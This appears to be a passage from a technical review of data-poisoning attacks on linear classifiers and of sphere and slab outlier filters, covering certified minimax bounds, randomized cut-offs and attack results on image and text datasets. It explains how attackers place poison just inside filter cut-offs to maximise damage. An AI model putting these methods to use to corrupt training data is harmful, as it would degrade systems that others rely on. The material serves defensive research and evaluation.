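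The test with 10% poison is closer to everyday use because the attacker could not see future examples. Its score was the error on clean examples over the whole stream, which also reflected any harm from discarding good data. Wang and colleagues tried cut-offs that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the clean examples, and keeping 70% or 90% usually gave the lowest error. Tighter filters slowed learning by discarding too many clean examples, while looser ones let the poison take effect too quickly.

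The slab still outperformed the sphere when the poison rose to 20% of the stream. It kept the error low, while the sphere typically kept it below the poisoned share. The best range includes Steinhardt and colleagues' 70%, but the experiment provides little evidence about Koh and colleagues' 95% because it tried nothing between 90% and 100%. The range also applies to filters with clean centroids and cut-offs taken from the clean stream, better conditions than most defenders have.

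IMDB had the highest error and the breast cancer records the lowest. Two artificial tasks help explain the difference. In both, points have length at most 1 and the attacker can add one poisoned point for every ten clean ones. In the first task, x is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Any one clean example is enough to learn this rule, so the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example has a value in only one of them. A single poisoned point can corrupt 1,000 weights, and it takes a separate clean example to correct each one. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a probability above 99%, an attacker can make the classifier get at least half of the first million clean examples wrong.

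### The cost in clean data

The same contrast affects how much clean data a defender can safely lose. Losing 30% of the examples does little harm when every example contains the whole pattern, but when each example covers only a few of many features, as in word-count data, the filter can remove the only examples of some words. In both artificial tasks, every clean point has length exactly 1, so a limit just below 1 would remove all the clean points and leave only poison to train the classifier.

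A filter also removes some kinds of points more often than others. Suppose 3% of a company's legitimate mail is in Spanish and the rest is in English. The Spanish messages contain words that are nearly absent from the class average, so they may get high sphere scores, and a 5% filter could remove every one. The classifier might then send all Spanish mail to the spam folder. That would add at most 3 percentage points to the average error on legitimate mail, which is easy to miss. Long messages face a similar problem because their raw word counts are higher, which puts them farther from the centroid.

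The slab also removes useful clean points, including those closest to the other class, which help a classifier place the boundary. In the two-dimensional example with s = 6, it removes about 13% of the clean points. About half of these are on the side facing the other class, and the rest are on the far side, where the sensible boundary already classifies them correctly with no loss.

When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the worst damage an attack could do, they assumed that training uses all the clean data. They argued that this makes little difference unless the filter is so aggressive that it removes important clean points. In a master's thesis, *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, Ou (2020) took the loss of clean data into account and reached a much less favourable view of the sphere filter. Ou computed the centroids from a clean set collected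 before the attack, then added poison equal to about 22% of the clean training data and placed it to do as much damage as the filter allowed. The classifier was a support vector machine, and the data were half of MNIST-1-7 and Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails.

On MNIST-1-7, the sphere filter preserved the classifier's accuracy only at cut-offs so tight that it rejected more than half of the incoming clean points. On Spambase, no cut-off prevented the loss of accuracy. Ou's explanation is that rejecting many clean points raised the poison's share of the remaining data, and this outweighed the benefit of keeping the poison close to the centroid.

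Ou recognised that the MNIST-1-7 result conflicts with Steinhardt and colleagues' finding that filters with true centroids protect this dataset. Ou attributed the difference to their assumption about clean data. That assumption probably explains part of the difference, but Ou also left out the slab, which stops poison from crossing to the other class.

Other filters in the thesis gave similar protection while removing fewer clean points. One trains a classifier on the clean set and removes new points with a high loss under it. With a cut-off of 1, it nearly eliminated the effect of the attack while removing 9% of the clean points on Spambase and 0.6% on MNIST-1-7. Another replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid, which is narrower in the directions where clean data vary less. It removed about 15–20% of the clean points on both datasets. Much of the sphere's loss of clean points therefore seems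 to come from its shape.

To compare cut-offs, Ou subtracted 0.2 percentage points from the defender's accuracy for every 1% of clean points removed. The penalty for losing half the clean data is then 10 points, which made the strict sphere filter on MNIST-1-7 not worth using. The size of the penalty is a judgement about the value of data, and a defender with plenty of spare examples could reasonably set it lower.

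### Choosing the cut-off at random

An attacker who knows a fixed cut-off can put the poison just inside it. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) proposes that the defender pick the sphere's radius at random from a short list. The attacker may know the list and the probabilities but does not know which radius the defender will draw.

Ou and Samavi modeled the choice as a game in which the attacker and the defender pick their radii at the same time. The attacker gains from each poisoned point that passes the filter, and gains more if the point is farther out. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for the clean points removed. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. They argued that a single fixed radius is very unlikely to be part of one. If the defender settles on a radius, the attacker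 puts the poison just inside it, and the defender would then do better with a slightly smaller radius. This continues until the defender loses more from removing clean data than it gains from shrinking the sphere. The only exception is when poison stops being harmful at the same radius where further tightening stops being worthwhile.

An equilibrium does exist if the defender can randomize. Its main condition is that, for every radius on the list,

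(damage done by a point at that radius) × (probability that the point passes the filter)

has the same value. If one radius offered the attacker more than the others, all the poison would go there, and the defender could loosen one of the other cut-offs at no risk.

Ou and Samavi tested this on Spambase with a support vector machine and an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. Their algorithm produced these two strategies.

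| Radii on the list | Share of points removed at each radius | Probability of each | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8%, 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 5.8%, 9.4%, 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

When the defender picks randomly between two radii, a poisoned point near the edge of the wider sphere passes only if the defender picks that sphere, which happens 51.2% of the time. A point inside the narrower sphere always passes. At equilibrium, a point at the narrower radius therefore does about half as much damage as one at the wider radius.

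Both strategies beat every fixed radius that Ou and Samavi tried, and using more than three radii made little difference. The evidence is thin, though, because the two strategies differ by half a percentage point, or about seven emails in a test set of 1,381. Ou and Samavi also estimated the damage at each radius from experiments with fixed filters, which they acknowledged as a limitation. Ou later found that random radii beat the best fixed one on both Spambase and MNIST-1-7, after counting the harm from losing clean data. For the loss-based filter, however, a single fixed cut-off was best.

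Randomizing the radius improves the average result but doesn't protect every training run. A defender who trains once has about an even chance of drawing the weaker of the two filters. Ou points out that the method suits systems that retrain often, because the good and bad draws then average out. It fails if the attacker can learn the chosen radius before submitting the poison.

### When the amount of poison is unknown

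The percentile approach and Ou and Samavi's algorithm both work best if the defender has some idea of how much poison to expect. Ou and Samavi's algorithm takes the expected number of poisoned points as an input. With the percentile approach, a defender who removes 5% of each class implicitly assumes that no class contains more than 5% poison. If there is no poison, the defender loses clean data without any benefit.

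A defender with clean reference data can set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the clean scores and count how many received points exceed it. If 12% do, rather than the expected 5%, something is wrong with the new data, and the filter removes all 12% without the defender having to choose a higher removal rate. The count misses any poison placed inside the cut-off. It can also be unreliable with a small reference set, since the 95th percentile of 100 clean scores depends on about five points.

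*TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for multimodal training data (data that combine types such as images and text) that sets the removal rate automatically, without being given the poisoned share. In a test where the filter detected more poison than a 5% removal budget could cover, removing a fixed 5% left the attack with a 97.6% success rate. But the automatic rate can also be too high. When an attack called TokenSwap made up 25% of the data, the filter caught all the poison but removed half of the dataset, including a third of the clean examples.

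A filter can remove enough points and still miss most of the poisoned ones. In *SAGE*'s tests on small colour photographs, an existing filter called Meta-Sift removed 1,000 images every time, twice the number of poisoned ones, but caught at most 105 of the 500. *SAGE*'s own method caught more than 480 while removing between 769 and 995 images.

When data arrive in rounds, the attacker can also adjust using what earlier rounds revealed. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) argues that a fixed removal rule is insufficient in this setting. It models trimming as a game in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, and looks for a rule that remains effective as the attacker adapts. Neither this work nor *TraceGuard* specifically addresses sphere and slab filters, whose users still have to choose a removal rate by judgement.

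## Calculating the worst damage an attacker can do

To judge the filters against every possible attack, not only known ones, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attack inside the feasible set F can cause.

The test loss is the trained classifier's average hinge loss on fresh clean data. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an upper limit on the test loss is also an upper limit on the test error. For example, a test loss of 0.06 means a test error of at most 6%.

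Searching directly for the poisoned set that maximizes test loss is difficult because every candidate set requires training a new classifier, and a search that improves the points gradually can get stuck at an attack far less damaging than the worst one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with an easier one, using some steps that are inequalities that always hold and others that are assumptions.

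### From test loss to a bound

Let C(θ) be the average hinge loss of a classifier θ on the n clean training points, and let P(θ) be its average hinge loss on the εn poisoned points.

The first step replaces the test loss with C(θ). This is an assumption, because a classifier can fit its training data and still do badly on fresh data, and an attacker might try to bring that about. Limiting the size of the weights prevents it if there is enough data. If θ has length at most ρ and no clean input is longer than R, then with probability 1 − δ the test loss and C(θ) differ by at most

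ρR × (√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)).

This limit holds for every such θ at once, so it also covers a classifier trained on poisoned data. At 95% confidence it is 0.028 × ρR for MNIST-1-7 and 0.076 × ρR for Dogfish, the smaller dataset. No clean point can have zero hinge loss unless ρR is at least 1, and at that value the Dogfish limit is already 0.076. This is large compared with Steinhardt and colleagues' bounds for the two datasets, which are below 0.1. The formula gives a worst case, though, and the real difference is usually smaller.

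The second step adds the loss on the poison:

C(θ) ≤ C(θ) + εP(θ).

This inequality holds because hinge loss is never negative. The right side is the total loss on the clean and poisoned points together, divided by n. The defender minimises this total in training, while the attacker tries to increase it. The drawback is that the bound also counts loss on the poisoned points as damage, which the defender has no reason to care about.

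The third step assumes that training uses all the clean data, an assumption Ou questioned. If the filter removes important clean points, the calculation can underestimate the damage. The assumed classifier has, by definition, the lowest possible loss on the full clean set plus the surviving poison, so the defender's actual classifier must have an equal or higher loss on those points. The assumption is reasonable only for a mild filter.

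After these three steps, the worst case is the minimax loss

M = max over poisoned sets in F of [ min over θ of C(θ) + εP(θ) ].

Poison outside F doesn't matter, because the filter removes it.

The fourth step swaps the maximum and the minimum. In M, the attacker chooses the poison and the defender then fits θ to it. After the swap, the defender chooses θ first, and the attacker responds with the worst poison for that θ. Going first can't help the defender, so the swap can only raise the value or leave it unchanged.

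The swap makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss to the total without affecting the others. The attacker does best by putting all εn points at whichever allowed point has the highest loss, which gives

U(θ) = C(θ) + ε × (largest hinge loss of θ at any point in F).

M is at most U(θ) for every θ, so any classifier gives an upper bound on M. The smallest value of U(θ) is the minimax bound. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh and colleagues derived the same bound for training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty adds a term to U(θ).

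### The most damaging point the filters allow

Calculating U(θ) requires finding the allowed point with the lowest y⟨θ, x⟩. The calculation treats the two labels separately and keeps the worse result.

With the sphere filter alone, a poisoned point can be up to r from its class centroid in any direction. Moving straight against the weights lowers y⟨θ, x⟩ fastest, so the worst point is

x = μ_y − y · r · θ/‖θ‖,

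and its loss is max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r‖θ‖).

The slab filter limits movement along the centroid line to c = s/‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, the cut-off divided by the gap between the centroids. If the sphere's worst point is already within that limit, the slab changes nothing. Otherwise the attacker moves c along the centroid line and uses the rest of the radius, √(r² − c²), at right angles to it. If the part of θ along the centroid line has length a and the part at right angles has length b, the largest loss is

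max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + c·a + √(r² − c²)·b).

In the two-dimensional example, with centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), r is 3 and c is 1.5. The table shows the worst points labelled +1 for two classifiers. By symmetry, the label −1 gives the same losses.

| Weights θ | Filters | Worst allowed point | Its hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | sphere | (−1, 0) | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | sphere and slab | (0.5, 0) | 0.75 |
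| (0.5, 0.5) | sphere | (−0.12, −2.12) | 2.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | sphere and slab | (0.5, −2.60) | 2.05 |

Adding the slab halves the worst loss for the first classifier but lowers it by only 3% for the second. With the sphere alone, an attacker targeting the second classifier moves the point 2.12 to the left and 2.12 down. The slab limits the leftward move to 1.5, which lowers the loss by 0.31. But the attacker can then move the point farther down, to 2.60, and stay within the sphere, which raises the loss by 0.24.

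The slab therefore protects a classifier to the extent that its weights lie along the centroid line. The difference between the two classifiers is greater in high dimension. With the 782 useless features added and the radius raised to 29, the slab reduces the worst loss from 14.5 to 0.75 for the first classifier, but only from 20.5 to 15.2 for the second.

### The bound for the whole example

U(θ) also includes the clean loss, so the best θ has to fit the clean data and limit the loss that poisoned points can add. The minimax bounds below assume that the two classes are equally common, every feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the clean training set is very large.

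| Filters | ε | 2 features, r = 3 | 784 features, r = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Sphere | 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| Sphere and slab | any | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With both filters, the bound doesn't depend on the amount of poison, because the second term of U(θ) is zero at the sensible weights θ = (2, 0), leaving only the clean loss. With the sphere alone and 784 features, the bound at ε = 0.3 is 1.3, the same as for θ = 0, which ignores the input. A loss bound above 1 doesn't limit the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

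This example suits the slab because the centroid line contains all the useful information. If a good classifier also needs weight at right angles to the line, each unit of that weight adds about 0.87 to U(θ) when r = 29 and ε = 0.03. The θ that gives the lowest bound then stays close to the centroid line and has a higher clean loss. How low a bound these filters give for a dataset depends largely on how well a classifier can do with the centroid line alone.

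Suya and colleagues used a simpler version of the bound to explain why some datasets are hard to poison. They evaluated it only at the classifier trained on clean data, and acknowledged that another θ might give a tighter limit. They also replaced the largest loss in F with the loss of a point misclassified by the full width of F along the weights. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised the ratio of class separation to this width from 0.01 to 0.11. But the width covers both labels together, so it doesn't capture the slab's main benefit, keeping each label on its own side. For θ = (0.5, 0) in the two-dimensional example with both filters, using the width gives a worst loss of 4.5 instead of 0.75.

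### Finding the bound and an attack together

For real data, Steinhardt and colleagues minimised U(θ) with an online-learning algorithm. It starts from θ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Find the allowed point with the highest loss under the current θ, and add it to a list.
2. Calculate U(θ), and record it if it is the lowest so far.
3. Adjust θ slightly to reduce C(θ) plus ε times the loss at that point, keeping the length of θ within ρ.

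After εn rounds, the lowest recorded value, U*, is an upper limit on M. The list contains εn allowed points, exactly the attacker's budget, so it is also a usable attack. Training a classifier on the clean data plus the list shows how much loss this attack achieves, and M can't be lower than that. The two results bracket the worst case:

loss achieved by the attack ≤ M ≤ U*.

Proposition 1 in Steinhardt and colleagues' paper shows that the distance between the two ends is at most the average regret per round. Regret, a standard measure in online learning, is the total loss of the changing θ over all the rounds, minus the lowest total loss that any single fixed θ would have had over the same rounds.

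The proof compares the average loss of the current θ over the rounds with that of the best single θ in hindsight. The current θ has loss U(θ) in each round, which is never below U*, so its average loss is at least U*. The best single θ is the classifier trained on the clean data plus the whole list, and its average loss is the loss that the attack achieves. The difference between these averages is the average regret, so U* can exceed the attack's loss by at most the average regret.

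When the loss is convex, known algorithms make the average regret shrink as the number of rounds grows. With a suitable step size, the algorithm used here makes it shrink at least as fast as 1/√(εn), up to a constant. On the Dogfish dataset, it runs for 54 rounds at ε = 0.03 and 540 at ε = 0.3, so the bound on average regret is about three times tighter for the larger budget. Koh and colleagues later added warm-up rounds and left the points from those rounds out of the attack, so that poorly trained early versions of θ would not influence it.

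When the attack's combined loss is close to the bound, the bound is not much higher than it needs to be, and no other choice of allowed points would raise that loss much further.

The gap between the upper bound and the damage from an actual attack is larger for text data because word counts must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this constraint when calculating the upper bound. That enlarges the feasible set F, so the bound is still valid but may be too high. A real attack has to obey the constraint, and finding the worst whole-number point is much harder. They solved this problem approximately for Enron. IMDB was too large even for that, so they rounded fractional word counts at random.

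### Why a high bound does not prove that a dataset is vulnerable

The example with a hundred clean points at x = 1 and x = −1 shows how far the bound can overstate the damage. Suppose a filter allows any point between −3 and 3 with either label. For θ between 0 and 1, the clean loss is 1 − θ, and the worst allowed point is x = 3 with label −1, which has a loss of 1 + 3θ. This gives

U(θ) = (1 − θ) + ε(1 + 3θ).

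If ε is below 1/3, the lowest value is 4ε, reached at θ = 1. An attacker who puts all the poison at x = 3 with label −1 achieves a combined loss of exactly 4ε, which matches the bound.

With 33 poisoned points, the bound is 1.32, but the trained classifier still has θ = 1 and labels every clean point correctly with zero loss. All of the 1.32 is loss on the poisoned points. With 34 poisoned points, the bound rises only to 1.34, but the classifier gets every clean point wrong.

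The excess comes from the second step, which added the poison's loss. Koh and colleagues point out that it is a particular problem when ε is small, because training can keep the total loss low by fitting the clean data and not the poison. Except at small ε, Steinhardt and colleagues found little excess on their image data, because the trained classifier fitted the poison almost perfectly and nearly all the combined loss was on clean points.

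A low bound is therefore good evidence that a filter works, but a high bound may only mean that the poisoned points are hard to fit. Showing that a dataset is vulnerable requires training on an actual attack and measuring the test error.

### What the certificate covers

For a given clean dataset, fixed feasible set F and ε, the certificate proves that no attack inside F can raise the combined training loss above U*. Extending this bound to test loss requires assuming that training loss is close to test loss and that the filter is mild.

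Calculating C(θ) also requires the clean data. A defender who has just received a possibly poisoned dataset can't separate out the clean part, so they can't calculate the bound. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method to assess a defense at the design stage, on several known datasets of the same kind. An email provider could, for example, calculate the bound on last year's carefully checked mail. A good result would be a reason to trust the filter on this year's mail, but not a guarantee.

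The loss must be convex too. The calculation assumes that training finds the best θ, but training a neural network can stop at a bad solution when better ones exist, and an attacker could try to cause this. The upper limit would therefore no longer hold for a neural network, although the method might still produce useful attacks. Proposition 1 also needs F to stay fixed, but F changes when the defender computes the centroids from poisoned data.

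Another limitation is the assumption that the attacker adds all the poison before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds for linear classifiers that keep learning while the attacker watches and adapts. In its model, each new example has a fixed probability of being poisoned, and the attacker can choose any point from an allowed set. The method is structured like the minimax bound. Any choice of a certain auxiliary function gives a valid upper limit on the attacker's long-run average success, and a better choice gives a tighter limit.

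Others have tried to calculate the worst case without substituting training loss for test loss. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the tampering, every training step and the count of test errors into one optimisation problem. As in Steinhardt and colleagues' method, every solution is a real attack and the solver also produces an upper limit, but here the attack and the limit are both measured by errors on a chosen test set. The method scales poorly. On an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver could only prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack when the attacker changed five labels or fewer. The results also apply only to a single starting point and order of training examples. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) develops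 global bounds for logistic regression, but a gap remains between its upper limits and the best attacks found.

Much of the later work certifies single predictions instead of average loss. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) certify how many training labels an attacker could change without altering the prediction for a given input. One method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and lets them vote. Each changed label can affect only one vote, so a prediction that wins by 60 votes to 40 survives at least nine changes. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, argues that this approach suits sensitive individual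 decisions such as loans or parole, because a bound on average loss can't rule out that an attacker has changed a particular decision. These certificates usually require a special training method and assume a different attacker. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, trained 10,000 classifiers for MNIST-1-7 and certified correct predictions for over 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned. Their attacker could slightly alter existing training images and the test image but could not add new examples, so the figure is not comparable with a minimax bound for the sphere and slab filters.

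## Attack budgets stopped on image and text data when the true centroids are known

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the two filters together using the true centroids, which a real defender would not know, so the attacker could not influence the feasible set. On both image datasets, the filters withstood every attack tried, up to the largest budget of ε = 0.3. On the IMDB reviews, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.03 nearly doubled the test error.

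### Up to 30% poison on the image datasets

At ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 3,902 points to the 13,007 in MNIST-1-7, or 540 to the 1,800 in Dogfish.

| Dataset | Clean test error | Test error under the tested attacks, ε up to 0.3 | Certified limit at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | at most 4% | 10% |

A 4% error means about 87 mistakes on the 2,163 test images of MNIST-1-7, compared with 15 for a classifier trained on clean data. On the 600 test images of Dogfish, it means 24 mistakes instead of 8. The certified limits are minimax bounds, so they hold only under the assumptions about test loss and mild filtering.

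Steinhardt and colleagues tried three attacks. The strongest used the points that their algorithm produces while calculating the bound, and its combined training loss matched the bound on both datasets. The attacker could have spread the poison out, but most of it was near a single point on the edge of the feasible set. On MNIST-1-7, all of it had the label −1.

The other two attacks were baselines from earlier work. One copies clean points and gives them the opposite label, using only copies that still pass the filters. The other moves poisoned points step by step, as Biggio and colleagues had done with their single image. Both did much less damage, apparently because label flipping was too weak and the step-by-step search got stuck. A defender who had tested the filters against only these two attacks would have overrated them.

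The certificate for Dogfish is less secure than the one for MNIST-1-7 because Dogfish has more features than training images, so a classifier can more easily overfit, meaning it fits the training data but not fresh data. Suya and colleagues attacked Dogfish with no filter in place, at ε = 0.03, and let the attacker see the test images. The error rose to 6.5% on the training images but 31.8% on the test images. The certified limit might therefore not hold for the test error against an attacker who can see the test images.

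### Whole words and the failure on IMDB

Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error on IMDB from 12% to 23% at ε = 0.03 by adding 750 poisoned reviews, even though these reviews had to have whole-number word counts and pass both filters. The classifier made about 2,750 more mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews.

The attack on Enron also did far more damage than the attacks on the image datasets. Label flipping failed on text, as it had on images. The step-by-step search relies on small changes, so it does not apply to data that must be whole numbers.

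On IMDB, the sphere and slab filters failed even with exact centroids. When poison has moved the centroids, estimating them more accurately therefore can't make these filters effective on that dataset, at least at the cut-offs Steinhardt and colleagues used.

The true worst case on text is uncertain because the bound, which allows fractional word counts, is well above the loss the attacks achieved. On IMDB, random rounding also weakened the attack.

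Random rounding turns a word count of 0.25 into 1 a quarter of the time and into 0 otherwise. This keeps the average count the same, but it moves the point farther from its centroid. If a word count has fractional part f, rounding adds

f(1 − f)

to the expected squared distance. Suppose the attacker designs a review with 400 rare words at 0.25 each, and the centroid is near zero for all of them. These words put the review at a distance of √(400 × 0.25²) = 5. After rounding, about 100 of the words have a count of 1 and the rest have 0, so the distance is about √100 = 10. A review designed to sit just inside the sphere would end up far outside it. The slab is less of a problem for the attacker, because rounding doesn't change the average position along the centroid line.

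Steinhardt and colleagues designed the reviews for a smaller radius than the filter allowed so that they would stay inside the sphere after rounding. Koh and colleagues point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that this precaution generally weakens the attack. Their own attack, which accounts for rounding, later reached 29% with the same budget, so the 23% is a lower bound on the most damage an attacker can do.

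### The best possible attack on a single feature

Steinhardt and colleagues attributed IMDB's vulnerability to its many irrelevant features, based on a plot of the data, but did not test this explanation. Six years later, Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for a simple case, then checked whether the same factors explained the results on real data.

In the simple case, there is one feature x, and the two classes are equally common, each following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The attacker can add points anywhere between −u and u with either label. The classifier labels x by the sign of wx + b, where training sets w to 1 or −1 and b to any number. Training on clean data gives w = 1. Suya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on u, the best attack uses the whole budget and needs points at only two locations, x = −u with label +1 and x = u with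 label −1.

The attack has one of two outcomes. In the milder one, w stays at 1 and the boundary shifts by some distance s. If the class centers are at −m and m, the error becomes

½Φ((−m + s)/σ) + ½Φ((−m − s)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The shift stops where the pull of the clean points on b balances the pull of the poison, that is, where

½Φ((s − m + 1)/σ) − ½Φ((−s − m + 1)/σ) = ε.

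In the worse outcome, w flips to −1 and the classifier gets most points wrong. Each poisoned point has a loss of 1 + u when w = 1 and the boundary is at zero, but no loss when w = −1. Training therefore produces the flipped classifier once ε(1 + u) is larger than the extra loss that flipping causes on the clean data.

The table gives the results of these formulas for three examples at ε = 0.3. The first has the same class centers and spread as the earlier two-dimensional example, measured along the centroid line.

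| Class centers | σ | Clean error | Error if the boundary only shifts | Value of u at which w flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 11.9% | 8.7 |
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 23.5% | 4.4 |
| −2 and 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 25.3% | 7.9 |

Moving the classes closer together halves the room an attacker needs to flip the classifier. Spreading each class out has little effect on flipping, but it puts more clean points near the boundary, where they are misclassified if the boundary shifts. A flip would raise the error to 97.7% in the first example and 84.1% in the other two.

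With ε = 0.03, the attacker would need a u of at least 96, 53 or 88 to flip the classifier, and a shift alone would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the error. A filter that limits u can therefore prevent the worst outcome in this model, but not the shift, which doesn't depend on u.

Real training can also change the size of w, which makes u matter more. Suya and colleagues simulated this with 3% poison and found that as u grew, training shrank w to reduce the loss on the distant poisoned points. This moved the two classes' scores closer together, so a small shift in the boundary caused more mistakes. The error rose gradually with u instead of jumping at one value, and rose more when the classes overlapped.

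### Eight datasets compared

To apply these ideas to data with many features, Suya and colleagues projected everything onto the weights of the classifier trained on clean data. They measured the separation between the projected class averages, the spread within each class, and the width of the region where the attacker could place points. Rescaling the weights changes these measurements but not the classifier's predictions, so they used ratios. They expected datasets with high ratios to be harder to poison.

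They attacked seven datasets with four of the strongest known methods, at ε = 0.03 and with no outlier filter. The table shows the most damaging result for a support vector machine on each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error, percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
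| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without points near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |

The attacks were too slow to run on IMDB, so the figure for its rise in error comes from Koh and colleagues, who attacked it with filters in place. An attack without filters might do more damage. Because Dogfish is so prone to overfitting, Suya and colleagues considered the errors on both its training and test images.

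The task in Adult is to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. Its clean error is the highest in the table, but poisoning barely raises it. The reduced version of Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest rise. A defender therefore can't judge how vulnerable a dataset is from a classifier's error on clean data.

The two ratios track which datasets resisted the attacks much better. Both are high on all three datasets that resisted and low on Enron. Logistic regression follows the same pattern, with a rise of 1.8 points on MNIST-1-7 and 33.1 on Enron.

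The comparison also supports the 2017 conjecture about irrelevant features. In the four standard datasets, the separation shrinks relative to the region as the number of features grows, from 0.23 with 784 features in MNIST-1-7 to 0.002 with 89,527 in IMDB. Similarity between the classes also matters. The attacks did more than twice as much damage on the task of telling 4s from 9s as on MNIST-1-7, which has the same number of features, because 4s and 9s look more alike.

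A weakness of these ratios is that they depend on which points are included. Suya and colleagues used only the test points that the clean classifier gets right, because they were trying to explain new mistakes. With all test points included, Adult's ratio of separation to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15 on the same basis, which would wrongly suggest that Adult is easy to poison. The other ratio, at 0.18, still puts Adult among the safer datasets.

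A correlation across eight datasets also doesn't show that these factors cause the differences, so Suya and colleagues varied the factors themselves on MNIST-1-7. They first raised the attacker's maximum pixel value from 1 to a limit c. Real images can't contain pixel values above 1, but raising the limit widens the attacker's region without changing the clean data.

| Highest pixel value c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
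|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in error, percentage points | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 15.6 |

This is good evidence that the size of the region matters. The evidence on separation is less clear. Suya and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the points, swapping those far from the boundary for copies of those near it. The rise in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points. But the ratio of separation to region width also fell by half, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of separation.

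A defender may be able to increase the separation by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from several neural networks. Features from deeper networks trained for longer gave higher ratios of separation to spread and to region width, and smaller rises in error. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. The correlations weakened to −0.66 for spread and −0.90 for region width when the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships, which is closer to how people use such networks in practice.

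### Whether the dataset or the filter gives the protection

MNIST-1-7 is hard to poison even without a filter, so the filters may explain less of the 2017 result than they first appear to. Other attacks on undefended MNIST digits seemed highly damaging, however. Biggio and colleagues needed only a single poisoned image, and *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reports that 20% poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%.

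These results come mostly from small training sets, such as Biggio and colleagues' 100 images. The 2018 paper attributes its large effect to a training set that was small relative to the number of features. Biggio and colleagues' single image was also the best of five attempts from different starting images, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). Without that selection, an attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error of 15–20%.

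On the full datasets, the attacker needs far more poison for MNIST-1-7 than for Dogfish. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, by Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), describes an attack that steers training toward a bad classifier the attacker has chosen as a target. At each step, the attack adds the point whose loss under the current classifier most exceeds its loss under the target, then retrains the classifier. They proved that the trained classifier approaches the target as the poison accumulates. The table shows their results for support vector machines without a filter.

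| Dataset | Error the attacker aimed for | Error reached | Points added | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5% | 5.4% | 1,737 | 0.13 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 9.8% | 5,458 | 0.42 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 15% | 14.1% | 6,192 | 0.48 |
| Dogfish | 10% | 10.2% | 32 | 0.02 |
| Dogfish | 20% | 18.0% | 89 | 0.05 |
| Dogfish | 30% | 28.3% | 169 | 0.09 |

They also calculated the minimum number of points any attack would need to produce the same classifiers. With too few points, some other classifier fits the combined data better than the target does, so training does not produce the target. For the three MNIST-1-7 classifiers, the minimums were 874, 3,850 and 4,904 points. These figures apply only to those classifiers, and a different one with the same error may take fewer points. In the 2023 tests, about 1,300 points raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 8.9%.

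Suya and colleagues compared attacks with and without the sphere and slab filters. In their 2023 threat model, the allowed region is fixed before the attack, so the attacker can't move the filters.

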